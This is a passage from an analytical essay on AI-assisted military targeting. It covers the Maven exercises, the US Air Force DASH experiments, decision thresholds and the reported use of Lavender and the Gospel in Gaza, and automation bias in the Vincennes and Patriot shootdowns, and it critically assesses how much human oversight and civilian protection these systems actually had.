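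In Iran, US forces went on to strike about 325 targets a day for more than five weeks. The Pentagon hasn't published how many of them came from the prepared list, which also makes the rate hard to compare with Gaza's. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, calculates an average of 478 targets a day in Gaza from Israel's announcement of 11,000 in the first 23 days. To estimate the checking time per target from either rate, one would need to know how many folders already existed and how many people were reviewing the new ones. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, concludes that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear.

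Information on targets prepared early can go out of date. A building that got 50 hours of work three years ago may have changed hands since, and old intelligence apparently led to the strike on the school in Minab. Even a thoroughly checked target therefore needs a short new check, and on the first day of a war a thousand of these checks are due at once.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence that a small staff can keep up comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding and identifying targets, narrowing them down to the lawful ones, ranking them, assigning them to guns or aircraft, and firing. The exercises progressed from basic simulations to live fire at practice targets. With Maven, Probasco writes, the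 corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in Iraq in 2003, which many consider the most efficient in American military history. The corps used about 20 people, while the 2003 cell drew on more than 2,000 staff.

The performance the corps matched seems to have been output and speed. Probasco reports that General Michael Kurilla, who then led the corps, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. She doesn't define "performance" or give a rate of mistaken identifications for either group. C4ISRNET reported, as another measure of speed, that the time to hand over a target digitally fell to under a minute. The date of the result is also uncertain, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put it in 2022 and CSIS puts it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

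The figure of 2,000 staff presumably includes the wider staff who supplied the dynamic targeting cell with images, intelligence and weapons calculations. Smith describes a cell in 2003, apparently the same one, as a team of 25 that developed over 3,000 targets in three weeks and assigned more than 2,000 of them for attack.

The saving in staff time depends heavily on how many people originally worked on the targets. Three thousand targets in 21 days is about 143 a day. Assuming ten-hour days, the 25 people had 105 minutes of staff time for each target, and 20 people doing the same work would have 84, a modest saving. If all 2,000 people worked on those targets, each target got 140 hours, and the fall to 84 minutes is enormous. The real saving is probably in between, because many of the 2,000 must have had other duties. A fair comparison would also count everyone who supports the 20. Probasco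 found at least 21 companies working on Maven, possibly as many as 70, and watched their engineers sit beside the soldiers during an exercise.

Even if 20 people can produce what 2,000 did, a count of targets processed doesn't show what kind of work was cut. Some of the other 1,980 people would have spent their days copying coordinates between systems, and cutting that work makes nobody less safe. Others would have checked the same image independently and occasionally disagreed about it. Checking is also easier in exercises than in war, because the organisers know what each target is, no enemy has spent years hiding it, and no civilians have moved in since the last photograph.

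Soldiers in the corps noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators switched algorithms off when their accuracy fell, and a contractor, MORSE Corporation, ran continuous tests. These are good signs, but they concern only object recognition, and a correctly recognised building can still be the wrong building to attack. The corps could test whether its 20 people catch such errors by slipping folders with known mistakes into an exercise and counting how many they find at different speeds.

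Army leaders have since set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If twenty people shared the work, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Probasco describes this as a goal for firing units, which could spread the work over many more people. Otherwise, the quality of the decisions would have to come mostly from work done beforehand.

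### Plans written by machine

The US Air Force has published more about errors, although for a different task. In a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software companies build tools in about two weeks and military crews try them on simulated problems. The tools mostly propose courses of action, such as which aircraft and weapon to send against a target and by what route. A larger experiment, MASH, combined several tools in May 2026.

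| Experiment | People without the tools | With the tools | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, summer 2025 | No figure given | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2, 2025 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Some of the machine's options would not work |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes; 48% of options viable | Under a minute | 97% of the best tool's options viable |
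| MASH, May 2026 | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time | No figure given |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the machines in DASH 2 were about 400 times faster than the people. Major General Robert Claude, who described the results, said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. A reviewer can spot an absurd plan in a few seconds, but spotting a wrong sensor takes an expert and more time, so the errors that survive as software improves may be the ones that take the most time and expertise to catch.

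Henley's official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more positive than the general's account, and TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* notes the contrast. Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par" with people's. She adds that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to over 90 percent.

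If 70 percent of 6,000 solutions are valid, 1,800 aren't, and a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need 100 hours to check them all. But no commander wants 300 solutions to one problem. If the software ranks its solutions well, a crew can check only the top three for each of the 20 problems. Henley doesn't report how often those top three work, which would be the useful measure.

The machines did best in DASH 3. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the best tool's options were viable twice as often as the human crews' options. But the comparison overstates the software's advantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems under time pressure. Most participants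 knew air operations, but some of the problems involved ships or electronic signals. Everyone got about 20 pages of reading beforehand. People forgot parts of it, while the company behind the winning tool had tidied every spreadsheet and translated every narrative into a form its software could use.

The figures also compare the best of several tools with typical human performance, and the organisers added the weather by hand because of limits in their simulation, so DASH 3 was a weak test of the mistake the general had described. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operations and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. Later events haven't supplied the missing evidence. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* gives one captain's estimate of how much faster his team worked in MASH. Henley's *DAF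 accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no times or error rates for a later DASH, in which a Space Force member led the crew.

Together, the experiments make it likely that software can already write usable attack plans much faster than a crew can, given well-prepared data. They provide little evidence about the checks that protect civilians. In DASH 2, for example, the crews started with a target that someone had already identified and had to find the best weapon for it, so a plan could be viable even if it meant bombing the wrong building.

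### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, an international relations scholar and former naval intelligence officer, argue in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) that AI will make people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a missile launcher. Judgement means deciding how much different outcomes matter, such as how much danger to the family next door is acceptable if the launcher can be destroyed. They argue that as AI makes predictions easier to produce, the demand for judgement grows, because a prediction is no use until someone has decided what should follow from it.

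Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machines can take over where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in much of logistics. Automation is risky where the goal is clear but data are poor, and they give a targeting error as an example. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require difficult judgements, so people there can use AI but must work hard to guide and audit it. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expected armed forces to need more capable people and more coordination among those people. In a 2022 article, they predicted that forces adopting AI would become more complex (abstract quoted in Mind Matters, *Study*, 2022).

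In Georgia Tech (2026), Lindsay responds to the reports from Iran by pointing to the countless people who keep such systems running, and concludes that AI is making humans more important. A reduction from 2,000 people to 20 doesn't clearly refute this, because the larger number is doubtful and some of the labour moved to the companies.

But a headquarters may not add reviewers even when their judgement becomes more valuable. In the invented headquarters, where a proper check takes 30 minutes, an extra reviewer adds nothing when 100 nominations arrive each day, because the 20 existing reviewers can check 400. With 1,000 nominations, she would give 20 more targets a proper check every day. Faster prediction has made her judgement much more valuable, as the theory implies. Her commander may still not hire her if superiors count only the targets struck. A company that neglects a valuable input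 loses money and notices, but when a headquarters neglects checking, much of the harm falls on people in another country.

The Pentagon's recent choices fit this reading. It cut the staff who work on protecting civilians while expanding Maven, although their job is largely the judgement that Goldfarb and Lindsay expected to become scarce. The cuts count against any forecast that armed forces will respond by employing more people to judge, but they don't refute Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim about what a force needs.

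Goldfarb and Lindsay also describe how one judgement can cover many cases. If a commander can define the conditions for an action in advance, machines can apply that definition repeatedly, which encourages an organisation to concentrate decisions at the top. For example, an officer might rule that any building a launcher has entered twice in a week counts as missile storage. Software could then apply the rule to 600 buildings, so that one careful decision replaces 600 hurried ones. But if the rule is bad, the software will apply it to all 600 buildings, and the organisation may no longer employ the reviewers who might have noticed the problem after the first few.

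Since 2020, software has also moved closer to what the two writers call judgement. A language model that ranks targets by strategic importance needs some view of what matters, which may come from the commander's orders, the wording of a request or the model's training. An officer with an hour can question the ranking and change it, but one with four minutes per target will probably start at the top of the list and so accept somebody else's priorities without deciding to.

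## Who decides how certain an AI output must be before an attack?

Software can score a million people by how closely they resemble known fighters, but commanders decide how high a score must be before the army attacks. This cut-off is the decision threshold, the level of confidence an organisation requires before it acts on a machine's output.

Suppose an army holds data on one million adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. At a strict threshold, its software finds 80 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 0.3 percent of everyone else. A loose threshold raises these figures to 95 percent and 2 percent.

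| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Added by loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 24,000 | 28,500 | 4,500 |
| Other people flagged | 2,910 | 19,400 | 16,490 |
| Total flagged | 26,910 | 47,900 | 20,990 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 10.8% | 40.5% | 78.6% |

People who aren't fighters outnumber fighters by 32 to one, so even a 2 percent error rate wrongly flags 19,400 of them. With the same software, a commander who loosens the threshold flags 4,500 more fighters and 16,490 more people who have nothing to do with the fighting.

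Loosening the threshold also makes old accuracy checks misleading. If officers check a sample of flags at the strict threshold, they will find that about 89 percent are right. If someone loosens the threshold a week later, only about 60 percent of flags will be right, and the officers won't know unless they check a new sample.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a flagged person is a fighter, B the benefit of attacking a fighter, and C the harm of attacking someone who isn't one. Leaving bystanders aside, an attack does more good than harm only if

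p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a commander thinks that killing the wrong person is nine times as bad as sparing a fighter, she should require a probability above 90 percent. If she thinks the two are equally bad, 50 percent is enough. Data can't determine which ratio is right, and the law of armed conflict doesn't specify a percentage. She also has to know how the AI's scores relate to actual probabilities, because a score of 90 doesn't guarantee that nine in ten people with that score are fighters.

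### The systems used in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-documented case in which officers reportedly changed such a threshold. The war began after Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages in southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, roughly half of them children, and Israel estimated that about 30,000 belonged to Hamas, proportions close to those in the invented example.

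Most of the public evidence comes from Israeli soldiers who spoke anonymously because describing military technology without approval is a crime in Israel. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and its *‘Lavender’* (2024) drew on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people for an investigation in December 2024. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), published in The New York Times the same month, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Some sources may have spoken to more than one outlet, so the reports may confirm each other less than they seem to.

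The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes places to attack. According to The Washington Post, it draws on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket. An analyst must vet each proposal before a senior officer adds it to the target bank, the army's store of targets ready for attack.

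According to +972 Magazine, Lavender's developers trained it on known members of Hamas and of a smaller armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it then gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phone or address could raise someone's rating. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a listed person entered his family's home. IEMed (2025) also describes Fire Factory, which Israel first used in combat in 2021 to plan air strikes quickly.

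The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this account. In a statement carried by Fortune (2024), the IDF called Lavender a database and denied using any AI system to identify operatives. In an official explanation (2024, last updated in October 2026), it acknowledges both the Gospel and Lavender but objects that press reports about them rely on unidentified sources. Kingsley's sources give the IDF some support, describing Lavender as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses.

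But a database can also hold scores, and three people told The Washington Post that Lavender did. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, described a system that rates people by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said in footage obtained by +972 Magazine, adding that people take the final decisions. He was promoting the system, so he had no reason to invent a threshold that would embarrass the army a year later.

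### More targets, and a lower bar

The best-known figures for the software's speed come from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff. In a 2023 interview with the news site Ynet, which +972 Magazine quotes, he said that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system generated 100 a day during the 2021 war.

On an annual basis that is a 730-fold increase, but the comparison exaggerates the software's effect. Kochavi compared a slow year with a few days of war, and by 2021 the army had also set up a directorate with hundreds of soldiers to produce targets. Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in 2014, before the directorate existed, so 50 a year cannot have been normal. The table uses +972 Magazine's totals for each war.

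| War in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | About 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| From October 2023 | First 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Israel already had the new system in 2021 but struck fewer targets a day than in 2008 or 2012. The daily rate tripled only in 2023, when commanders wanted a far larger campaign and had widened the range of people and places officers could attack.

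The army then ran short of targets. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force used up much of its pre-war target bank within days, and five officers said that superiors encouraged many of them to propose a certain number of new targets each day. The practice may be older than the war. A source who worked in the targets directorate told +972 Magazine that staff there saw the number of targets they produced as the measure of their performance.

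A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said superiors shouted at his unit to bring more targets, so on days when too few people had a high enough rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At broader settings, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers, who rescue people from rubble. The invented example follows the same pattern, as nearly four in five of the people added by the loose threshold aren't fighters.

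B. doesn't say who approved the lower threshold. Another officer described a related decision that he made on his own initiative. One day, because the number of attacks had fallen, he added about 1,200 people to the software that tracked when targets came home. He said such decisions "were not made at high levels". If he is right, senior commanders set the demand for targets and officers well below them decided how to meet it.

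According to B., Lavender's list reached 37,000 people at its peak. The IDF denies that such a kill list existed, and the figure would count people the software marked, not people Israel attacked. Israel itself estimated that Hamas had 30,000 members. If both numbers were right, at least 7,000 people on the list did not belong to Hamas. Some of them would have been members of Islamic Jihad, and the estimate of 30,000 was approximate, so the gap is only a reason for suspicion.

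### The 90 percent sample

The most widely repeated figure about Lavender is an error rate of 10 percent. +972 Magazine reports that officers at first used the software only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred flagged people by hand and found that Lavender had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. Later works usually take the figure from this article. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, for example, cites it and adds that nothing indicates that the IDF had a process for correcting the model while using it.

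A random sample of a few hundred is enough for a rough estimate of accuracy. If the staff checked 300 flagged people and found that 270 had been flagged correctly, the true accuracy was probably between 86 and 93 percent.

It is less clear what the staff who checked the sample counted as correct. Hamas had an armed wing, but it also ran Gaza's government and employed police officers and clerks, so a person could be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If those staff used the same loose definition, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as correct. The share of people on the list who weren't fighters could then have been well above 10 percent even on the day of the test.

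The figure would also have become outdated, because the list would have grown less accurate as thresholds were lowered, as B. described, and as people lost their phones or lent them to relatives during the war. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a militant had passed to a son, a brother or a stranger. Multiplying 37,000 by 10 percent to get 3,700 misidentified people is therefore unreliable, since the two figures may refer to different thresholds and different definitions of a fighter.

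B. nevertheless defends the software. Everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He has a point, because analysts who compiled lists by hand in the same weeks might have made more errors, and nobody has published their error rate. This is a good reason to let software make the first selection, but it doesn't explain why the army stopped requiring a proper check of the results.

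### Twenty seconds or five hours

The claim that officers spent 20 seconds on each target also comes from B., who was describing one check on alleged junior militants. The officer listened to a recording to make sure that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. The case then went to an assessment of civilian harm. Other sources told +972 Magazine that listening to the recording was the only human check on whether the software had found the right person. The IDF replied that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate.

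The Washington Post reports a much wider range, from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, soldiers needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and two people said that the army reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier described poorly trained troops in the Gaza division who attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person said that at times the only confirmation required was that the target was male.

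Kingsley's explanation, that practice differed between units, is the most plausible way to reconcile these accounts. Some officers confirmed a person as a militant only if they heard him talk about his own role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units it was enough for Lavender to list him. The IDF denies that this was policy and says that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

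In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how West Point cadets use algorithmic advice, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call reports that reviewers had only seconds "likely incorrect". They argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. Their source is The Washington Post's investigation, which does suggest that checks lasting seconds were not the general rule. But it also contains the two accounts of minimal or missing checks, which agree with B.'s. Some units probably did make minimal checks, or none, for alleged junior militants early in the war. No public count shows how many targets got 20 seconds and how many got five hours.

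Kahn and colleagues are more convincing when they emphasise the rules. B. said he did dozens of these checks a day. Even 90 checks, at 20 seconds each, would take only half an hour, so they can't have filled his day. Each check was short mainly because the procedure required so little of him. One of his colleagues, an officer who defended the lists, justified this to +972 Magazine by saying that it was worth spending an analyst's time on a senior commander but not on a junior militant, and that the army was willing to accept the resulting mistakes.

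A commander who has already accepted an error rate of 10 percent has little reason to require longer reviews, so the threshold and the short checks probably came from the same decision. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that Lavender's list could have been a useful starting point, like search engine results, if the IDF had employed enough analysts to examine every name on it.

### How many civilians a strike could kill

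The Israeli army set a separate limit on how many civilians officers could risk killing. According to Kingsley, at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 the military leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was one of the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five civilian deaths, and rarely ten or more.

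The other reports give similar figures. Two of +972 Magazine's sources put the limit for an alleged junior militant at 15 or 20 civilians. B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, dropped to five, and then rose again. At five, B. said, it was hard to attack a man whose whole family was at home. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told The Washington Post that in 2014 the accepted figure had been one civilian for a high-level militant.

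Commanders accepted far greater risk to civilians for a few senior targets. Four officers told Kingsley that generals or political leaders occasionally approved strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians. One of +972 Magazine's sources said the army authorised about 300 deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander. By contrast, the American general Peter Gersten said that in the war against the Islamic State his forces usually allowed no civilian deaths when targeting a low-level commander, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15.

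The Israeli limits changed several times. On 8 October the high command capped the number of civilians that strikes could endanger at 500 a day in total, then removed the cap two days later. From 5 November officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat, and by late January they needed it for nearly all such strikes. The IDF acknowledged to Kingsley that its rules had changed after 7 October but said it had consistently followed the law. It told +972 Magazine that officers assess each target individually and don't attack if the expected harm would be excessive.

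The fixed limit matters legally because proportionality depends on what a particular attack would achieve. An officer might reasonably accept some civilian deaths to stop a rocket crew that is about to fire on a town. If the rules allow 20 deaths for any fighter, he no longer has to weigh those deaths against what would be gained by killing a particular man that night while he is asleep at home. +972 Magazine's sources say that nobody made that comparison case by case for junior militants.

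A limit also depends on an accurate estimate of how many people are in the building. Kingsley describes a shortcut that many officers used because they often lacked time to trace residents' phones one by one. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, compared phone use in each with pre-war levels to estimate how many residents remained, and assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as its surroundings. A soldier told The Washington Post that his unit's display turned green when occupancy was 25 percent or less, which meant the building could go to a commander for a decision. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose phone battery was dead.

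On 16 November 2023 Israel bombed a house on the edge of Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. Most of the neighbourhood had left. If a quarter of the residents had stayed, the formula would have estimated four people in the house. There were 52, because relatives had moved in for shelter, and by the surviving brothers' count at least 42 of them died. An officer using the formula could have believed that the strike was far below a limit of 20 when it endangered 52 people.

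The IDF told The Washington Post that its tools have reduced harm to civilians. It would struggle to show this, because 11 officers told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike. Without those counts, nobody could compare the estimates with the results and correct the formula.

### Engineers and analysts

Unit 8200 had meanwhile been losing some of the people best placed to question a score. Yossi Sariel, who took command in February 2021, had written a book under a pen name that described human analysts as a bottleneck. He predicted that within five years, technology could replace 80 percent of intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages. The Washington Post reported, citing one person, that 60 percent of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technology by October 2023, twice as many as a decade earlier.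 Three people said that the unit had cut its Arabic specialists, removed leaders it considered resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that didn't work on data mining.

Arabic specialists matter because they can tell what a score is based on. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the unit's early software couldn't distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. If a greengrocer used the word nine times in a week, an engineer might see only the repeated use of a suspicious word, but a good linguist would probably realise that the man sold fruit. An internal audit later found that some of the unit's language tools misinterpreted important slang.

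Senior commanders also received reports that did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources, so they could not apply a stricter standard to the algorithm's findings. An analyst could look up the source, but one former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew it.

Two former senior commanders go further and say that the focus on AI was a significant reason the 7 October attack surprised Israel. Junior analysts in Unit 8200 could once take warnings directly to top commanders, and the two believe this culture had eroded. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel but couldn't get a meeting with the unit's leaders in time. Sariel declined to comment. The two former commanders may be right, but they are judging somebody else's reforms after a disaster, and Israeli intelligence also dismissed warnings before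 the 1973 war, when it had no such software.

### The same rules without the software

Some of the deaths in Gaza would have happened without any AI. The death of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, is the clearest case because Israel attacked him in two wars. In 2014 officers telephoned his neighbours and dropped a small projectile on the roof as a warning before they bombed his house, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023 the air force dropped a one-ton bomb on his family's building without warning and killed him and 20 of his relatives, according to Kingsley. By then Israel had known who he was for at least nine years, though software may have helped locate him that evening. The order of 7 October had made warnings optional and raised the number of civilians an officer could put at risk.

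The attacks on towers and public buildings didn't depend on AI either. According to IDF figures cited by +972 Magazine, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes high-rise blocks, banks and universities. Intelligence sources said the aim was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas, while the IDF says it attacks only military targets. Israel had also bombed such buildings in 2014, and an officer can find a tower block on an ordinary map. The formula that failed the Malaka family could also be worked out on a calculator.

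David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, concluded from this sort of evidence that if things were going wrong, it was because people had "the wrong rules" and not because the machines were malfunctioning, he told The National (2024). An early RUSI commentary similarly argued that Israeli officers knew about and accepted the civilian deaths, and that military lawyers had to approve every target. The evidence about the phone formula weakens part of this argument, because officers who relied on the formula often had only a poor idea of who was inside. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, also attribute the problem mainly to how the systems are used, since they think the Gospel and Lavender could in principle pass a legal weapons review.

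The software probably made the greatest difference to the families of low-ranking fighters. B. told +972 Magazine that Israel didn't know who most of these men were before the war because it had not routinely tracked them. In earlier wars, an officer had to gather evidence against each person, find his address and work out when he was home, which was feasible for a few dozen senior commanders. Doing this by hand for tens of thousands of men would have taken far longer than a few weeks. Without Lavender, many of these men's homes would not have been on any list, nor would the homes of civilians it flagged because they had a militant's old phone or shared a militant's name.

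The total number of expected civilian deaths that an army's rules permit depends on the length of its target list multiplied by the limit for each target. If an army can name only 500 fighters and allows 20 civilian deaths for each, its rules permit up to 10,000 civilian deaths if it attacks them all. With the 26,910 names that the software produces at the strict threshold, the same limit permits more than 538,000. No army would come near that figure, since it would run out of bombs or change its rules first. If the limit is zero, the rules permit no expected civilian deaths, however long the list is.

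It is hard to say how much of this multiplication took place in Gaza, partly because the sources disagree about dates. +972 Magazine reports that the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. One of its sources says the mass bombing of junior militants' homes lasted only the first week or two, which would mean that most of the bombing came before the approval. Another says the army began tracking everyone on the list only some weeks later, when ground troops were already in Gaza. The IDF could settle this by publishing which strikes began with a name from Lavender.

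Other sources told +972 Magazine that in 2014 and 2021 the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of those with military value after ten days to three weeks. Without the software, Israel could still have kept bombing in 2023, perhaps by choosing more towers, but it would have found it much harder to keep naming individual men to target.

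## When do trained crews trust a machine too much or too little?

Some Israeli officers accepted Lavender's lists because their rules allowed it, but people can also trust a machine too much or too little without such rules. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative.

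The usual military examples are two American air defence accidents. In 1988 a warship's crew misread accurate radar data and shot down an airliner. In 2003 missile crews believed false warnings and shot down allied aircraft. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the two systems involved to contrast the Navy, whose procedures favoured the human, with the Army, whose procedures favoured the machine.

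### The airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but several of the crew believed it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The captain, Will Rogers, fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

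The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He calculated that Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. The aircraft was heading straight for the ship at five or six miles a minute and didn't answer warnings. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend.

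Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then a crewman reported that it was descending, and Rogers ordered the launch 20 to 30 seconds later. Three others agreed with the crewman, but Crowe couldn't tell whether they had reached that view independently.

Aegis displayed altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling. To tell, an operator who read 12,000 feet had to find or remember an earlier figure and work out the difference during a gun battle. Ding (2024) recounts in *Machine Failing* that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for showing the rate of change. Jaffe had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems in the Vietnam War. He lost the argument, and he recalls that the Navy discussed the written software requirements with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours. After the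 shootdown, Crowe recommended looking into an "ascending" or "descending" indicator.

Ding gives two possible reasons for the false report. Someone may have read the shrinking distance to the aircraft as its altitude. Or Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a distant carrier. A crewman who asked about the old number would then have received correct information about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner.

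Kahn and colleagues, in their study of West Point cadets, present the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output. But Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", so the crew had no such identification to reject. The airliner was transmitting a civilian signal, but an operator also picked up a military code. His equipment was probably still set to the airfield's range, since he had to adjust the range by hand, and the code may have come from another aircraft there. The accident is better evidence that people who expect an attack can misread good data than that they distrust machines.

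The Navy's orders also made firing more likely. After an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987 and killed 37 sailors, commanders received revised rules of engagement which stressed that they didn't have to wait to be shot at. Captains could then fire when they were less sure that an attack was coming.

Crowe concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably and that the altitude report was unlikely to have determined his decision to fire. But Crowe was judging his own service, and he had been wrong about the aircraft's altitude before. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had first said publicly that the aircraft was diving and outside its usual air corridor, but investigators found that it was climbing and inside the corridor. He may still be right about Rogers, because a captain ready to fire at any unidentified aircraft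 that kept coming might have fired even if he knew it was climbing, in which case a better display would not have saved the airliner.

### Crews trained to believe the software

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 about ten days later, killing three airmen in all. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him, but nobody was hurt.

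The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified three main faults. The equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones performed very badly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries got little information from other radars. The Army ran the system largely automatically and trained operators to trust its software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by their own side.

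Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American crews, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. So 18 percent of the engagements were mistaken, although only about one friendly flight in 20,000 ended in a mistaken engagement. A crew could therefore have heard, truthfully, that the system almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile, and still have trusted its warnings too much. Real missiles were so rare that false alarms made up a large share of the alarms, as with the fighters in the invented example of a million adults.

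John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls that the Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's ballistic missiles came too fast for slower methods, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was very pleased with the results. It then shortened training and assigned less experienced people to the crews.

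Later tests showed that the software sometimes confused one type of object with another, but instructors didn't pass this on. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews practised fixed drills that they could pass without ever having to doubt the screen. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at keeping track of everything else in the air.

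Automation had also changed the crews' job from controlling each engagement to supervising software that did most of the work. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the accidents, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to a British inquiry, which Ding quotes, the crew that hit the Tornado had about one minute to decide, but Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds.

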